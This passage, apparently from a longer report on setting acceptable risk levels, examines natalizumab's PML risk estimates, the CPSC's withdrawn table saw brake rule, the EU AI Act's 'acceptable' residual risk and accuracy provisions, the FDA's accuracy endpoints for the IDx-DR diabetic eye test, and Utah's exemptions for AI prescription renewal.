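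The same risk may be acceptable where rotavirus kills many more children. The hospital estimates that rotavirus caused 20 to 60 deaths a year in the United States before vaccination, compared with about 500,000 worldwide. Where parents can't easily get medical care, a vaccine with RotaShield's complication rate could save far more infants than it harmed.

### From one rate to several

In 2008 two European patients who were taking natalizumab without other MS drugs developed PML, so avoiding combinations had not removed the risk. Follow-up identified three factors that raise it: more than two years of treatment, earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system, and antibodies to the virus that causes PML, which indicate past infection. In January 2012 the FDA cleared a blood test for the antibodies. The agency put the risk at 11 per thousand for patients with all three factors and below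 1 per thousand for those with only the antibodies, The Hospitalist reported.

Doctors can now also use the antibody index, a measure of the level of antibodies in the blood. The European Medicines Agency, or EMA, published these estimates in 2016 for patients who have the antibodies, in cases of PML per thousand:

| Months on natalizumab | Index 0.9 or less | Index 0.9 to 1.5 | Index above 1.5 | Earlier immune-suppressing drugs |
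|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 25–36 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 4 |
| 61–72 | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 6 |

The first three columns of rates are for patients who had never taken immune-suppressing drugs. The highest estimate is 100 times the lowest. For patients without antibodies, Biogen's *Safety considerations* gives a rate of 1 in 10,000, about the same as the rate of RotaShield's complication. These patients still need regular retesting, because 3% to 8% of them become positive each year.

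*New Algorithms Improving PML Risk Stratification in MS Patients Treated With Natalizumab*, a study of 36 European hospitals, found an even wider range of risk, from under 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 50. But 35 of its 1,307 patients had developed PML, several times the usual rate, so the upper figure may be too high for patients in general.

The overall average rose as people stayed on the drug longer. By 2013 it was 3.04 per thousand, above the top of the 2006 confidence interval, and *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab*, a later review, reports 4.08. That average is of little use to a patient deciding whether to start or stop the drug. Several fairly well-tolerated MS pills have also become available, and Temple expected that fewer people would need to take the risk as a result.

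### Objections to judging case by case

Critics of the 2006 decision thought the committee had been too easily persuaded. *Tysabri*, an article in the drug-regulation trade publication The Pink Sheet, said Biogen Idec had "brilliantly convinced" the advisers, and reported a warning from the drug's discoverer of a possible public health disaster. Wray stressed that the drug was potentially fatal and MS was not life-threatening. Psychiatric Times described patients and neurologists pushing for the drug's return. That pressure doesn't make the decision wrong, since people who know the disease well ought to influence it, but a less organised group of patients might have had less success with the same evidence.

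By September 2013 there had been 401 cases of PML. With a survival rate of 70% to 75%, that suggests roughly 100 to 120 deaths among well over 100,000 people treated. Whether this was the predicted disaster depends on how much weight one gives to the relapses and disability the drug prevented.

Case-by-case judgement is also hard to predict. The average rate of PML has risen to about four times the 2006 estimate, and natalizumab is still on sale. Jones and Katz wrote that the FDA was watching the rate closely and saw no need for action. They didn't name a rate that would prompt it to act, so the maker of a similar drug would have had little idea what to expect.

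Critics usually object that a single limit would ignore a drug's benefits. An FDA rule against any drug with a serious side effect in more than 1 in 2,000 patients would have kept natalizumab off the market but not RotaShield. Pharmaceutical Executive reported that industry experts saw the committee's vote as a sign that traditional weighing of risks and benefits still worked.

This is a good argument against a single limit for all drugs, but not against a limit for one drug and one group of patients. The FDA could, for example, state in advance the rate of PML at which it would reconsider natalizumab for patients with a high antibody index, and TOUCH already collects much of the data this would require.

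## Product safety law: table saws and the EU AI Act

Product safety law, too, can forbid excessive risk without naming a rate. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can set a mandatory standard for a product that poses an "unreasonable risk of injury". In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies to reduce the risks of certain AI systems until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". Someone then has to work out what these words mean for a particular product. For table saws, that question was before the CPSC for 22 years.

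### A brake for table saws

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a table. The user pushes wood into the blade by hand and sometimes touches it. In April 2003, Stephen Gass and others from the company SawStop asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require a system that would prevent or reduce the resulting injuries. SawStop's own system brakes the blade when it detects contact with skin.

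The CPSC's last proposal, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), explains what the law requires the agency to find before it can issue such a rule. The rule must be reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk, and its benefits must "bear a reasonable relationship to its costs". It must also be the least burdensome requirement that would adequately reduce the risk. If industry has adopted a voluntary standard, the CPSC must find that the standard probably won't reduce the risk enough, or that too few firms will follow it.

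The test for an unreasonable risk is roughly whether someone could reduce it at a justifiable cost, not whether it exceeds a maximum injury rate. A fairly small risk may therefore be unreasonable if the remedy is cheap.

The proposed rule set a numerical limit on the severity of injuries, not on how often they happen. When a probe standing in for a finger meets the spinning blade at one metre per second, the blade may cut no more than 3.5 mm into it. The testing organisation UL had put the boundary between simple and complex cuts at 4 mm below the surface of the skin, and the CPSC subtracted half a millimetre because the probe lacks the outer layer of skin. In the CPSC's tests, saws from SawStop and Bosch cut between 1.5 and 2.8 mm into the probe. People would still touch the blade as often as before, but most of them would need little more than a bandage. A laboratory can check this kind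 of limit directly, which is impossible for most of the limits on reactors and aircraft.

### What an injury costs

The CPSC estimated from a special study of accidents in 2017 that table saw blades caused 49,176 medically treated injuries a year. Hospital emergency departments treated 26,501 of them, and the rest come from a statistical model. With about 8.2 million saws in use, that is 6 injuries per 1,000 saws a year. At the injury rate for bench saws, which are small and portable, about one in 18 bench saws would injure somebody during its ten-year life.

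The CPSC valued these injuries at $3.97 billion a year, or $80,650 each. Medical costs and lost work made up 31% of the total. The other 69% was pain and suffering, which the CPSC estimated from jury awards in product liability cases. Amputations accounted for 9.1% of the injuries and 55.3% of the cost, an average of about $490,000 per amputation and $40,000 per other injury.

These values had risen a lot. CPSC staff estimated that there were 67,300 injuries a year in 2007 and 2008, at a total annual cost of $2.36 billion, or about $35,000 per injury. The 2023 proposal counted 27% fewer injuries but put their total cost 68% higher. Inflation explains only part of the increase.

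Estimates of what the rule would cost came largely from companies with an interest in the answer. For bench saws, the low figure started from SawStop's prediction that prices would rise by no more than $150. The high figure started from a range of $100 to $800 supplied by the Power Tool Institute, which represents manufacturers and opposed the rule. The CPSC adjusted both for inflation, then added replacement parts and the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw:

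| | Bench saws | Contractor saws | Cabinet saws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries per 100,000 saws a year | 559 | 951 | 306 |
| Injury costs over a saw's life | $3,503 | $5,750 | $12,865 |
| Share a brake would avoid, at 90% effectiveness | $3,153 | $5,175 | $11,579 |
| Cost of the rule per saw | $338–$1,210 | $531–$1,376 | $576–$1,276 |

Contractor and cabinet saws are larger and last longer. The figures for cabinet saws look odd because they imply that an average injury cost about $246,000, five times as much as on a contractor saw. A few severe cases in a small sample could produce this gap.

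The CPSC expected net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion from one year's table saw sales. It had assumed that brakes would avoid only 90% of injury costs, because they can't help someone who has switched them off to cut wet wood or whose hand is moving very fast. But it left that adjustment out of its final calculation. Including it lowers the estimate to about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, so the expected benefits still exceed the costs.

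The value placed on pain affects the result more. If medical costs and lost work make up 31% of the total cost of injuries from bench saws, as they do for all saws, counting only those would cut the benefit of a brake from $3,153 to about $980, which is between the low and high estimates of the rule's cost. Jury awards are a debatable guide to what pain is worth, but without pain, the estimate would count only hospital bills and missed work when someone loses a finger.

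The figures also imply a tolerable injury rate. At the high cost estimate, the brake on a bench saw would cost more than it saved if injuries fell below about 215 per 100,000 saws a year. At the low estimate, that threshold would be about 60. These are rough markers, because the law requires a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits, not an exact balance. Both thresholds would fall if brakes became cheaper. Congress probably could not have written such a rate into the law in advance.

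### Objections and withdrawal

The dispute was partly about whether the industry's voluntary standard was already working. Since 2010, the standard has required a newer type of detachable blade guard. Emergency departments treated an estimated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, with no significant trend in between. Many users take the guard off to see the blade or make certain cuts. In the 2017 study, 22 of the 25 injured people whose saws had the newer guard weren't using it.

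But the same study found that the risk of injury was about seven times as high on saws that did not meet the standard. The CPSC doubted this result because it came from a single year, the type of guard was unknown in a fifth of cases, and careful people may be more likely to buy newer saws. The national figures seem more convincing, because many of the bench saws sold before 2010 would have worn out by 2021, and a sevenfold reduction in risk should have been visible in those figures.

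Manufacturers also objected to the price. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* warns that the cost of saws would more than double and that small manufacturers might go out of business. The CPSC conceded much of this. It expected the price of the cheapest bench saws to rise from under $150 to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by 17% to 50%. Seven of the 23 firms supplying the American market were small, and any of these that couldn't license the technology would probably have to leave the market.

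Another objection was that SawStop held patents on the technology it had asked the government to require. In 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred imports of Bosch's competing saw for infringing two of those patents. The CPSC estimated royalties at about 8% of a saw's wholesale price but did not count them as a cost, because they only transfer money between parties. That is standard in cost-benefit analysis, though buyers or rival manufacturers would still have to pay them. Two SawStop patents had expired by 2023, which weakened the objection somewhat.

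CPSC's commissioners voted 3–2 to publish the first full proposal, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017), and 3–1 to publish a revised version in 2023. The agency withdrew the proposal in August 2025, under new leadership. *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) gives no new estimate of injuries or costs for table saws. The agency also rescinded its guidance on the value of a statistical life, the sum it assigns to preventing one death, arguing that the guidance inflated the benefits of regulation.

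The formal notice in the Federal Register (2025) took effect on 29 September 2025. The CPSC would need a new proposal to regulate blade contact. Consumer advocates called the decision "politics and cruelty", according to ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws*.

The CPSC had a detailed estimate of the injuries, yet it reached opposite conclusions under the same statute within two years. People who want a brake can still buy a saw that has one, but SawStop's cheapest cost $900 in 2023. For everyone else, the accepted rate is by default six injuries per 1,000 saws a year.

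### Acceptable risk and appropriate accuracy in the AI Act

The EU AI Act applies product safety methods to software. Its strictest requirements for systems that may be sold cover "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. It also includes AI that serves as a safety component of products such as lifts and medical devices. (The most capable general-purpose models have separate duties.)

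Article 9 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to manage risk for as long as the system is in use. The provider has to identify and estimate known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and take measures against them. The residual risk, which is the risk left after those measures, must be "judged to be acceptable" for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but that phrase doesn't specify who judges it.

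Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act does not specify a number. The provider has to declare the level, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand.

Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications, and in tests it wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants. The software passes if the company set its threshold at 5%, but needs improvement if the threshold was 3%. Neither article's wording rules out a threshold of 5%, or even 10%. The company also chooses which applicants to test the software on and how to count the errors.

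### Who fills in the number

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring, education and credit, assess their own compliance. They can do so by following harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the European Commission requests from European standards bodies. Once the EU has officially published a standard's reference, systems that conform to the standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

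CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the two main European standards bodies, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It adds guidance on what evidence might support those criteria and on how to set them where fundamental rights are at stake. A company that follows the draft will have to write down and defend its limit, which is useful, but the company still chooses that limit.

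The accuracy standard is at an earlier stage. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists it as prEN 18229-4 and says it covers terminology, requirements and guidance for AI in any sector. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, gives the project's start date as 4 August 2026. Because the standard is meant to cover uses as different as exam grading and border control, it is unlikely to set a maximum error rate for either.

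Outside assessors check AI systems in some sectors. A provider of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, generally needs an outside assessor unless it applies the harmonised standards in full. AI in a medical device or a lift goes through the existing assessment for that product, which often involves an outside assessor. The assessor can refuse a certificate if the company's reasoning is poor, but it has no official acceptable error rate to apply, and the company pays it.

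After a system is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand the provider's documents and order the provider to correct or withdraw the system. They can act even against a system that meets every requirement if they find it still presents a risk. Companies can challenge these orders in court, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what "acceptable" and "appropriate" mean. The authorities and courts are the only decision-makers here with clear public authority, but they mostly act case by case, after people have used the system.

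They will also have to wait. The high-risk duties were originally due to start applying in August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on companies' quality management. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late standards among its reasons for amending the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, and set new dates:

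- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She argues that the EU has only given itself more time. People who want stricter limits could make the same complaint, since a later deadline doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

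### "As far as possible" or within reason

The EU's institutions disagreed over how far providers should have to reduce risks. The European Commission's 2021 draft required them to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". The Commission took this wording from the EU's rules on medical devices but left out the condition that reducing a risk should not worsen the balance between benefits and risks. Read literally, the draft would have required providers to add every available safeguard, whatever it cost.

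The member states' governments, acting through the Council, wanted to limit the duty to risks that a provider could reasonably reduce through design or information. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, proposing that residual risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", that providers reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", and that they involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant.

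Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, largely sided with Parliament. They argued that "as far as possible" sounds strict but leads companies to hide where they stop reducing risk. Their evidence comes from medical devices. An international standard had allowed manufacturers to weigh cost, much as British safety regulators do when they require risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The European Commission objected in 2010, and the standard's European version was changed to exclude economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about where manufacturers should stop. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document.

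Companies then tend to rely on the "state of the art", which in medical devices has come to mean something like good industry practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that industry practice can change for commercial reasons. Google, for example, said it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepts, in order to keep up with OpenAI. If a court treated large companies' practice as the legal standard, a decision like Google's could lower the standard for everyone.

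A reasonableness standard would make it explicit that safety is being weighed against cost and usefulness. In negligence law, courts consider how likely and how severe a harm is, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the usefulness of the activity. Driving at five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths, but few people would accept such slow travel. Fraser and Bello y Villarino do not want cost and safety to count equally, so they suggest keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) as a possible compromise.

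They take seriously the objection that engineers at a company with a product to sell are poorly placed to make such judgements. They answer that the judgements need civic legitimacy, so regulators with political authority should guide them and the people affected should have a say. Standards bodies can't provide that legitimacy alone, since they consist mostly of industry insiders with little experience of human rights. Civil society groups often lack the money, eligibility or standing to take part.

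This is a good argument against the "as far as possible" standard, although the evidence shows confusion and concealment among manufacturers, not that patients were worse off. It is a less complete argument for a reasonableness standard. In its analysis of table saws, the CPSC weighed costs against benefits about as explicitly as anyone does, and this did not produce agreement. But outsiders could see that the result depended heavily on the value placed on pain and on whose cost estimate they believed.

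The adopted Article 9 is a compromise. Providers must reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", which is close to Parliament's wording, but the article covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, which is close to the Council's. The provision requiring remaining risks to be "judged" acceptable omits Parliament's "reasonably" before "judged" and the reference to outside stakeholders. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "technically feasible" is workable only if other parts of the article soften it. Some of those parts survived, so a company could argue that cost counts, though an authority could dispute this.

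### One number or none

The best argument for the Act not setting an acceptable error rate is that uniform thresholds can't work across so many uses, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out. Even for table saws, the tolerable rate depends on the type of saw and the price of a brake. Technology also changes faster than legislation, so ordinary systems might by now do better than a threshold fixed in 2024 would require.

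If the law doesn't set a limit, the seller does, at least until an authority intervenes. A provider that chooses a lenient threshold can sell sooner and spend less on testing. Competition may encourage stricter thresholds, since customers can compare the declared accuracy of rival products, but that works best when the customer is also the person at risk. The person injured by a table saw is often the one who bought it. When software that screens job applications wrongly rejects someone, the applicant loses a chance at the job, and the employer that bought the software may never learn which good applicants it turned away.

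The CPSC could propose a limit for one product under a law that names no rate, and the EU can do something similar. The European Commission can issue guidelines on Articles 9 and 15, and where standards fall short it can adopt "common specifications", which providers must follow unless they can justify an equivalent solution. A specification for hiring software could set a maximum rate of wrongful rejections, or at least require every provider to measure that rate in the same way and publish it. Currently, providers declare the software's accuracy to employers in the instructions for use, but they record their reasons for accepting the remaining risk in a technical file for the authorities, which applicants have no general right to see.

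## An autonomous eye test and the accuracy the FDA required

American rules for medical devices don't set a minimum accuracy for AI either, but for one eye test, the developer and the FDA agreed on accuracy figures before the trial began. The test, IDx-DR, checks for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage that diabetes causes to the retina at the back of the eye. In April 2018 it became the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. Its maker, IDx, now trades as Digital Diagnostics, and the test is now called LumineticsCore (Digital Diagnostics, *FDA Permits Marketing of LumineticsCore*).

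More than 24,000 Americans lose vision to diabetic retinopathy each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx designed its test for the clinics these patients already visit. A staff member with four hours of training photographs each retina twice. The software then either reports "more than mild" disease, which means the patient should see an eye specialist, or recommends another test in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result and the clinic has to retest or refer the patient.

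### The trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. IDx paid for the trial, and its lead researcher, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, had founded the company. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept the results from IDx until it ended.

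Certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of each eye to establish who really had the disease. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has graded eyes for many drug trials, then graded the pictures by majority vote. Both the software and the readers produced a result for 819 people. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it.

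The paper reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The FDA's decision summary, which the medical software consultancy Innolitics reproduces, also gives the unadjusted figures, 87.4% and 89.5%. The sensitivities differ because the paper uses a statistical correction for small samples, which here amounts to adding half a patient to each outcome (173.5 ÷ 199). The specificities differ because the researchers sought out people with high blood sugar partway through the study to find enough cases of disease, and the paper's figure estimates what the specificity would have been without this change.

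### How the result met an 85% endpoint

The trial's stated endpoint for sensitivity was 85%, yet the 95% confidence interval extended below that, from 81.8% to 91.2%. IDx-DR could still pass because the statistical plan only required the researchers to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, with a 2.5% chance of wrongly doing so for each. This meant the lower end of each confidence interval had to be above the corresponding figure. The researchers assumed a sensitivity of 85% when calculating how many patients to recruit, but never tested whether the true sensitivity was above it.

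A third pair of figures connects the other two. Abramoff, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images*, a paper with several FDA staff among its authors, explain that IDx-DR had to exceed 80% on both measures in the population as a whole. The endpoints are slightly above 80%, and the values to rule out are the same distance below it:

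| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Value the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Minimum for the population | 80% | 80% |
| Stated endpoint | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result, with 95% confidence interval | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

IDx-DR would have passed even if the trial had needed to rule out a detection rate below 80%. A weaker product might have failed that test. About 161 detections among the 198 patients, or 81%, would have been enough to pass the test the researchers actually used.

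The accuracy requirement was also more lenient about missed disease than about false alarms, which seems the wrong way round for a screening test. According to the plan, the figures partly reflect expected enrolment. People with the disease are harder to find, so a trial measures sensitivity less precisely than specificity, and allowing a wider margin for sensitivity keeps the trial to a manageable size.

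These distinctions are easy to overlook. The FDA's summary lists 85% and 82.5% as "performance thresholds". *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a later study of a different system, describes them as cut-offs the FDA had mandated.

### Errors per thousand patients

The paper puts the base rate of more than mild disease in the trial at 23.8%. (198 out of 819 is actually 24.2%, but the difference hardly matters here.) The search for people with high blood sugar raised it. Among the 500 participants recruited without that search, the rate was 19.4%, and in a clinic that already screens its patients well it could be lower still. For every thousand patients who receive a result, the errors would be:

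| Base rate | Accuracy | Missed cases | Needless referrals | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.8% | As in the trial | 30 | 71 | 75% |
| 23.8% | 80% on both measures | 48 | 152 | 56% |
| 10% | As in the trial | 13 | 84 | 51% |
| 10% | 80% on both measures | 20 | 180 | 31% |

The 80% rows are closer to the error rate the FDA was prepared to accept. At a 10% base rate, that would have allowed more than two needless referrals for every correct one.

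Most of the cases IDx-DR missed in the trial were not the most dangerous ones. It missed one of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. When the researchers also counted swelling visible only on a three-dimensional scan, it missed four of 51. It detected all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the advanced stage in which fragile new blood vessels grow.

The table leaves out people without a usable result. IDx-DR couldn't grade the images of 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease, and the Wisconsin readers had no complete grading for another 40. If the software had been wrong about all of those 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

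### Who chose 80%, and why

IDx talked with the FDA for eight years before it got the go-ahead for a trial, according to FDAnews' *Profile*. Abràmoff said in Retinal Physician's *Conversations in Retina* that the company chose the Wisconsin centre as its standard of comparison. The researchers designed the study, and the FDA advised on endpoints and statistics. Medicine Iowa, a University of Iowa magazine, reports that the share of patients with usable images also became a measure of success during the talks with the FDA.

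*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024), which reports a trial of a successor product, gives the most specific account of the 80%. It attributes the figure to "an extensive FDA led Delphi process" involving clinical experts from around the world. In a Delphi process, experts give their judgements separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The 2021 paper discusses minimum criteria at length but doesn't explain how the 80% was derived. The figure seems to be a negotiated expert judgement, though the developer is the main source for how it was negotiated.

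Patients had less input than they did when the FDA weighed the risks of natalizumab. The agency noted that IDx's submission contained no specific information on patients' perspectives.

The 80% minimum may have been based on how well ophthalmologists perform. The 2018 paper cites earlier studies in which they found 33%, 34% or 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale. The 2021 paper mentions only the two lower results. The minimum is more than double 33% but only slightly above 73%, so how demanding it is depends on which study is closer to ordinary practice.

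A later comparison supports the low figures. The review *Artificial intelligence-driven transformations in diabetes care* reports that the rival system EyeArt had a sensitivity of 96%, compared with 27% for eye doctors examining the same patients. But the doctors had a higher specificity, 99% compared with EyeArt's 88%. Perhaps doctors tend to pass over early signs that don't yet need treatment but that a reader grading photographs would count as disease.

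The FDA's published reasoning relies more on the consequences of errors than on how well doctors do. A needless referral leads to an eye examination the patient should have every year anyway. A missed case may delay treatment, but the disease usually progresses slowly, so the next screening is another chance to find it.

That second chance is of limited help, because if the software misses a case, it will probably miss it again until the disease becomes more visible. In a separate study, staff tested 24 people with IDx-DR ten times each, and 23 of them got the same result every time. The FDA also expected patients to keep seeing an eye specialist about other conditions, but many of the people this test is for don't see one.

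That gap in care is the best argument for accepting some misses. An FDA official, Malvina Eydelman, said about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor yearly, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. The 2024 paper cites insurance claims suggesting that only 15.3% have regular eye examinations. It proposes judging a test by the share of all cases in a population that it finds, which is roughly:

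share of cases found = sensitivity × share of patients tested × share of tests that give a result

Suppose half of patients see an eye doctor, and doctors find 73% of the cases among those patients. They then find about 37% of all cases. IDx-DR would find as many if it reached 44% of patients, or just 20% if doctors find only 33% of cases among the patients they see. This is a good reason to use the software, but it doesn't show that the minimum sensitivity should be 80%, because a test with a sensitivity of 50% would also find more cases than doctors do now if everybody took it.

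Expert opinion can produce an impractical minimum too. Abramoff and colleagues describe a survey in which 80% of paediatricians wanted a strep throat test for children to have a sensitivity of at least 95%. No feasible test under consideration could achieve that.

### Clearance by similarity to an earlier device

IDx-DR had to go through De Novo, the FDA's procedure for new types of device that pose low or moderate risk. The FDA granted the request on 11 April 2018, 89 days after receiving it. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* explains that the decision also created a category for similar products, and that later entrants could use IDx-DR as their "predicate", the earlier device with which a new one is compared.

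Most devices that need the FDA's permission reach the American market by this second route, known as 510(k). The company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning that it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. The FDA has cleared several rival eye tests this way, most recently iHealthScreen's iPredict-DR in July 2026.

The regulation for the category requires companies to measure sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative answers under realistic conditions, with confidence intervals, but it sets no minimum for any of them. The performance goals a device has to beat in its trial therefore vary between products. AEYE-DS, which the FDA found substantially equivalent in November 2022, had goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, according to Innolitics. These goals allow slightly more missed cases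 and fewer false alarms than IDx-DR's endpoints.

AEYE-DS found 93% of cases, but the trial included only 57 people with the disease, so its true sensitivity could have been between about 83% and 97%. In one analysis, its specificity fell slightly short of the goal. Innolitics reports that, according to the filing, this posed no risk because sensitivity was high. The FDA cleared the device, so missing a performance goal doesn't automatically keep a product off the market.

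Updates can need even less new evidence. The company tested version 2.3 of IDx-DR on images from 850 participants in the original trial. According to Innolitics, sensitivity and specificity rose by about half a percentage point or less, while the share of patients who received a result fell from 96.4% to 95.2%. Reusing images is cheap and allows a direct comparison between versions, but Abramoff and colleagues warn that each reuse makes developers more likely to fit the software to those particular cases.

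Comparing each device with the one before could also let accuracy decline gradually, if every new version may be slightly worse than the last. A fixed minimum would prevent that if everyone measured accuracy against the same reference. The choice of reference made a large difference for LumineticsGo, the successor product in the 2024 trial. It uses a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina. Its sensitivity per eye was 79.6% against the full Wisconsin examination, but 97.3% against Wisconsin readers who saw only the handheld images. Those readers themselves found 67.2% of cases when measured against the full examination.

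LumineticsGo had a sensitivity of 79.6%, with a lower confidence bound of 75.1%. This met the trial's endpoint, which only required ruling out a sensitivity below 75%. It missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, although the researchers wrote that none of the 14 qualified for immediate treatment. They calculated that it would still find more cases than the original if it reached at least 7% more patients. The FDA had not yet authorised LumineticsGo when they published the trial.

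### Is an accuracy trial enough?

Critics of medical AI think regulators accept too little evidence. DIA Global Forum's *AI in Drug Development* argues that most AI models should go through prospective randomised trials, as most drugs do. IDx-DR's trial was prospective, as were only nine of the 81 AI studies in a review that Abramoff and colleagues cite. But the trial measured whether the software agreed with expert readers, and didn't follow patients to see whether fewer lost their sight.

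High accuracy doesn't guarantee better outcomes. Abramoff and colleagues give the example of software meant to help radiologists read mammograms. The FDA cleared it based on a study showing high accuracy, but when researchers examined its use in practice, women whose radiologists used it had worse outcomes than women whose radiologists did not.

They also explain why a randomised trial of an autonomous test would be difficult. Some patients' treatment would have to depend on the software alone, with no doctor allowed to overrule it, so a wrong answer could leave someone untreated. Blindness from diabetes can take years to develop, so patients who might benefit from the test would have to wait for the results. They argue that a study of accuracy may be sufficient where researchers already know how a diagnosis relates to later harm.

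This reply is fairly convincing for diabetic retinopathy. Without treatment, patients at the level of disease IDx-DR is meant to detect have about an 18.5% chance of reaching the proliferative stage within three years, compared with at most 1.8% for those below it. Few other conditions have such well-studied grading scales. Still, a correct referral helps only if the patient can get to a specialist and afford treatment.

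### Accuracy after sale

Less is known about IDx-DR's accuracy in everyday use. Studies in Europe have found sensitivities from 65% in Germany to 100% at a Spanish hospital, but they are hard to compare because their patients and reference standards differed. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* pools real-world studies of various systems and gives an average sensitivity of 95% across 10 studies and 45,785 people. Those studies compared AI with trained human graders, often a less strict standard than the full Wisconsin examination.

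A clinic can't easily measure the test's error rate on its own. Specialists discover needless referrals when they examine the patients, but a patient whose disease the test missed goes home with a reassuring result. To find the missed cases, a clinic would have to give full eye examinations to some of the patients it has cleared, and Abramoff and colleagues point out that doing this routinely would undo much of the saving in cost and effort.

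The National Health Council, an American patient advocacy group, wants strong monitoring of products after they go on sale in exchange for any loosening of the rules they must meet beforehand. The FDA's special requirements for retinal diagnostic software cover testing, staff training, labelling and a plan for handling software changes, but they don't require the company to keep measuring how many cases its product misses.

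## Prescription renewal by AI in Utah and the agreement rates required

Utah lets AI systems renew prescriptions under temporary exemptions from its licensing rules. The state requires a system from the company Legion Health to have an agreement rate, the share of its decisions that reviewing physicians endorse, of more than 98% at first and more than 99% later. Another company, Doctronic, also has to report the agreement rate for its similar system, but its contract sets no minimum.

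### A year's exemption from licensing rules

Utah's legislature passed SB 149, the law behind these exemptions, in 2024. The law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce. The office can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its director, Zach Boyd, said the programme is for products without a "good regulatory pathway", in some cases because current law forbids them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

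Only licensed professionals may normally prescribe. Utah and Doctronic signed a contract in October 2025 (*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*) in which the state promises not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company for letting its AI authorise renewals. The promise lasts 12 months, and Doctronic can ask for one extension of up to another 12. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Patients keep their right to sue. The system went live in December 2025, according to Deseret News (2026).

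Doctronic's AI can renew about 190 common medicines, for conditions such as asthma, high blood pressure and depression. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or handle controlled substances. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software then checks Surescripts, a national record of dispensed prescriptions, for a more recent version. It asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, what else the patient takes, and whether they have had side effects or changes in their health. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician for a decision.

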